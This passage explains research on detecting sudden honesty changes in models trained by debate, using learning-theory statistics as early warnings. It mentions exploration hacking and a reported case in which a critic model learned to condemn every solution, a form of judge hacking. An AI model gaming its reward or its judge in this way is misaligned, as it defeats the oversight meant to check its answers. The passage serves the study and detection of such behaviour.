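UK AISI asks whether measurements like λ can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty during training, and which training conditions lead to which outcome. It also mentions susceptibilities, which measure how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. These might show that a debater could easily get more reward if it were trained on slightly different debates. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs this kind of evidence against exploration hacking.

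Applying the theory to debate will be difficult. The formula above is for Bayesian learning from a fixed source of data, and gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning only in some respects. In reinforcement learning, the data changes as the model improves, and UK AISI knows of no earlier work on extending such theories to that case. Debate adds a second player whose behaviour also changes, so a solution that is stable for Alice today may lose after Bob's next update.

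According to Resolution, singular learning theory probably won't be enough alone. It might identify the "knobs" of training, such as when to intervene, but not how to set them, because that depends on what behaviour people want. Scalable oversight, through debate or a similar method, is supposed to provide those settings by specifying which behaviour to aim for. Debate would in turn depend on learning theory to reach its equilibrium.

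Researchers could now try UK AISI's suggestion to track the curvature of the loss and similar statistics during fine-tuning with oversight methods, to see whether the model goes through sharp transitions. The open-weight runs by Wells and colleagues would suit this well, since the transcripts show when in training their critic learned to condemn every solution. If the statistics changed shortly before the critic did, developers would have an early warning of judge hacking that doesn't require an answer key.
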